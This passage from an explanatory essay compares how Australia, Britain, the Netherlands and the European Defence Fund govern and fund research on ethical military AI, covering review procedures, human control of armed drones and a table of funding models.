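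### Australia's five questions

Australia's defence department started with a three-day workshop in Canberra in mid-2019, where its research arm, the Defence Science and Technology Group, brought together 104 people from 45 organisations. The air force and the Trusted Autonomous Systems Defence Cooperative Research Centre co-sponsored it. Devitt, Gan and colleagues wrote up the results in *A Method for Ethical AI in Defence*, which the Australian Department of Defence (2021) released in February 2021.

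They sorted the subject into five facets, each with a question:

- Responsibility: who is responsible for AI?
- Governance: how is AI controlled?
- Trust: how can AI be trusted?
- Law: how can AI be used lawfully?
- Traceability: how are the actions of AI recorded?

Most of the questions on the Australian list concern the people around the machine. Three of the five items closely match the Pentagon's principles that AI should be responsible, governable and traceable. The list adds an item on law, but this covers how people can use AI lawfully, not whether the machine itself will follow the law.

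The method gives project teams a checklist, a risk matrix and a plan for legal and ethical assurance, according to GovTech Review's *Defence publishes AI ethics technical paper*. Teams are supposed to use them from design to deployment. iTnews' *Defence considers ethical checklist for AI* quotes the report's call for "repeated testing, prototyping and reviewing", which is more demanding than filling in a form once. But the report is not official policy, so a team that ignored it would not break a rule.

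*A Method for Ethical AI in Defence Applied to an Envisioned Tactical...* (Gaetjens, Devitt and Shanahan, 2022) applies the method to a planned system in which one person manages several uncrewed vehicles. The exercise exposed gaps in the defence department's policy. According to the Defence Science and Technology Group, the department needed to act on issues including operator training and a framework for who is accountable for decisions "made by and with AI". Finding these gaps before the system was built was useful, but the exercise could not show whether a machine designed this way would behave any better, because there was no machine to test.

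The Trusted Autonomous Systems centre is the part of the Australian effort most like a research programme. The defence department provided most of its money, according to Open Forum's *An ethical role for AI in defence*. Two of the method's four authors, Kate Devitt and Jason Scholz, belonged to the centre, so people whose job was to make autonomous systems trustworthy also helped write the ethical questions. The workshop was a small part of a larger investment in ethical AI for defence, according to a library entry for *A method for ethical AI in defence*, so it would be wrong to judge Australia's research by its checklist alone. Australian researchers also have American funding through the University of New South Wales's contract under ASIMOV.

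### Britain's reviewers

The UK Ministry of Defence adopted its AI principles in *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible* (June 2022). The Responsible Technology Adoption Unit, a government unit outside the ministry, helped to write them and describes its role in *Enabling the responsible use of AI in defence* (2022). The five principles are human centricity, responsibility, understanding, bias and harm mitigation, and reliability. The Pentagon's list does not include the word "harm".

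The UK Ministry of Defence turned the five principles into instructions in November 2024 with *JSP 936 V1.1 Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024). Staff who develop or use AI must follow the principles and national and international law. The directive also covers safety, security, quality and assurance over a system's whole life. In a cover note, the ministry says it must adopt AI "at pace" and assure Parliament and the public that it is doing so safely.

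UK Defence Journal's *MoD publishes report on responsible military AI* reports that every major organisation in the ministry has since appointed a senior officer to oversee compliance. This makes a specific person in each organisation responsible for ethics, which a set of principles alone does not do. According to the UK Ministry of Defence's *MOD AI Ethics Advisory Panel minutes* (2024), the panel discussed the point that "Responsible AI is not free", because it needs training, skilled staff and technical assurance.

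The directive is public, but the accompanying toolkit for assessing ethical risk is not, according to *Supporting Resources*, part of a website that the ministry's own laboratory helped to create. The website is a product of defence research, a set of cards meant to get project teams talking about the principles. For autonomous weapons, *Principles into Practice* recommends training operators to understand the machine, making its workings transparent, and continuing to monitor its behaviour. All three measures help a person supervise a weapon, but none would stop the weapon from carrying out a supervisor's bad decision.

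In June 2026 Semafor, relaying a Financial Times report, said British defence officials were considering whether to lift the requirement that humans always choose targets. One official argued that "our adversaries won't care about having a human in the loop". Other NATO countries were having similar debates.

If Britain did drop the requirement, the ministry would need more machine ethics, at least in principle. A human operator who picks each target can notice that a fighter has dropped his rifle. If a machine picks the targets, somebody has to show that it will detect this too, and reviewers would have to ask for evidence they don't need now. But if officials relax the rule because an enemy is moving faster, they will be under pressure to accept whatever evidence is ready.

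### The Dutch laboratory

The Netherlands funds research on the ethics of military AI, which makes it the closest of these cases to what DARPA's critics ask for. Leiden University's *ELSA Lab Defence* describes a four-year project, between 2022 and 2027, on the ethical, legal and societal aspects of AI in defence. The money comes through the national research council. Five ministries, including defence, launched the funding call, according to the Netherlands AI Coalition, and a researcher at TNO, a large applied research organisation, won the award for the defence laboratory.

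The laboratory is a consortium rather than a physical facility. The Netherlands AI Coalition's *The Defence ELSA Lab* assigns legal work to Leiden University and the Asser Institute, ethics to Delft University of Technology, and technical work to TNO and the Dutch defence academy. The partners are to develop a method for analysing, designing and evaluating military AI, including uncrewed aircraft, in its context. They also plan to study how the public and defence staff experience military AI and how those experiences change over time.

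The Dutch laboratories are unusual in studying whether operators feel free to reject a machine's advice. An engineer can give a drone operator a button for doing so, but only a study of operators can show whether they feel free to press it. According to Security Delta's *ELSA Lab Defence for Responsible AI Usage Officially Launched*, the laboratories also involve the general public, who have no obvious place in a DARPA programme.

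DILEMA, a separate Dutch project, deals more directly with the technology itself. The Asser Institute's *About the Project* describes plans to identify where people must keep a role in military decisions, and then to work out how engineers can keep the technology within legal and ethical limits. The researchers intend to turn their findings into technical standards and testing protocols. The national research council funds this project too.

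Civilians administer the money, which gives the researchers some distance from the army that might use their results, but they aren't completely independent because the defence ministry helped launch the laboratory's call. This arrangement may also leave them with the problem Arkin had, that nobody in particular is waiting for the answer. These are descriptions of plans, so they show what research the Dutch fund but not what it has changed.

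### What each model leads people to study

A company might want to build software that lets one person direct 20 armed drones. If each drone needs a decision every two minutes on average, the operator has to make one every six seconds.

To get money from the European Defence Fund, the company would have to explain how the operator keeps meaningful control. It could describe a screen with an approve button and say, truthfully, that the operator can refuse any attack. British reviewers would keep asking about the system after the grant, including whether it was reliable and its operators had enough training. Dutch researchers could use a simulator to find out how many drones operators can each supervise before they start approving attacks without considering them. If the limit were four, the Commission would have a reason to reject the company's claim, and the British reviewers could enforce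 that limit.

The table compares the models by the safety properties they encourage people to study.

| Model | Examples | Properties it favours | Main weakness |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Condition of money | European Defence Fund | Lawful targeting, human control, intelligibility | Applicants gain nothing by exceeding the minimum |
| Research topic | Dutch laboratory, DILEMA, ASIMOV | Any property a funder will pay for; so far mostly human control, lawful behaviour and ways to measure them | Nobody has to use the results |
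| Review procedure | Britain's directive, Australia's method | Reliability, intelligibility, resistance to attack, clear responsibility | Reviewers depend on tests that somebody else has to invent |

Conditions and reviews, like the Pentagon's rules, create demand for evidence but rarely fund the research behind it. A funder that only sets conditions will therefore tend to get descriptions of existing safeguards.

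None of these funders is known to have made the refusal of unlawful orders a goal, though their rules would allow it. The European exclusion covers machines that choose and attack people without human control. If a drone could decide for itself only to refuse to fire, it would not attack anyone without human control, so the fund could pay for it. A British reviewer could count the same ability as harm mitigation, or mark the drone down as unreliable if it sometimes refused lawful orders.

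This is evidence against the idea that DARPA is unusual in neglecting conscience. The agency has gone further than the European fund in one respect, because ASIMOV pays people to measure how a weapon itself behaves. However, the European Union, Britain, Australia and the Netherlands share much of their law and military thinking with the United States, so their agreement is weaker evidence about armed forces in general than four unrelated cases would be. It also doesn't show what China's defence funders pay for, and finding that out would require evidence from Chinese documents.
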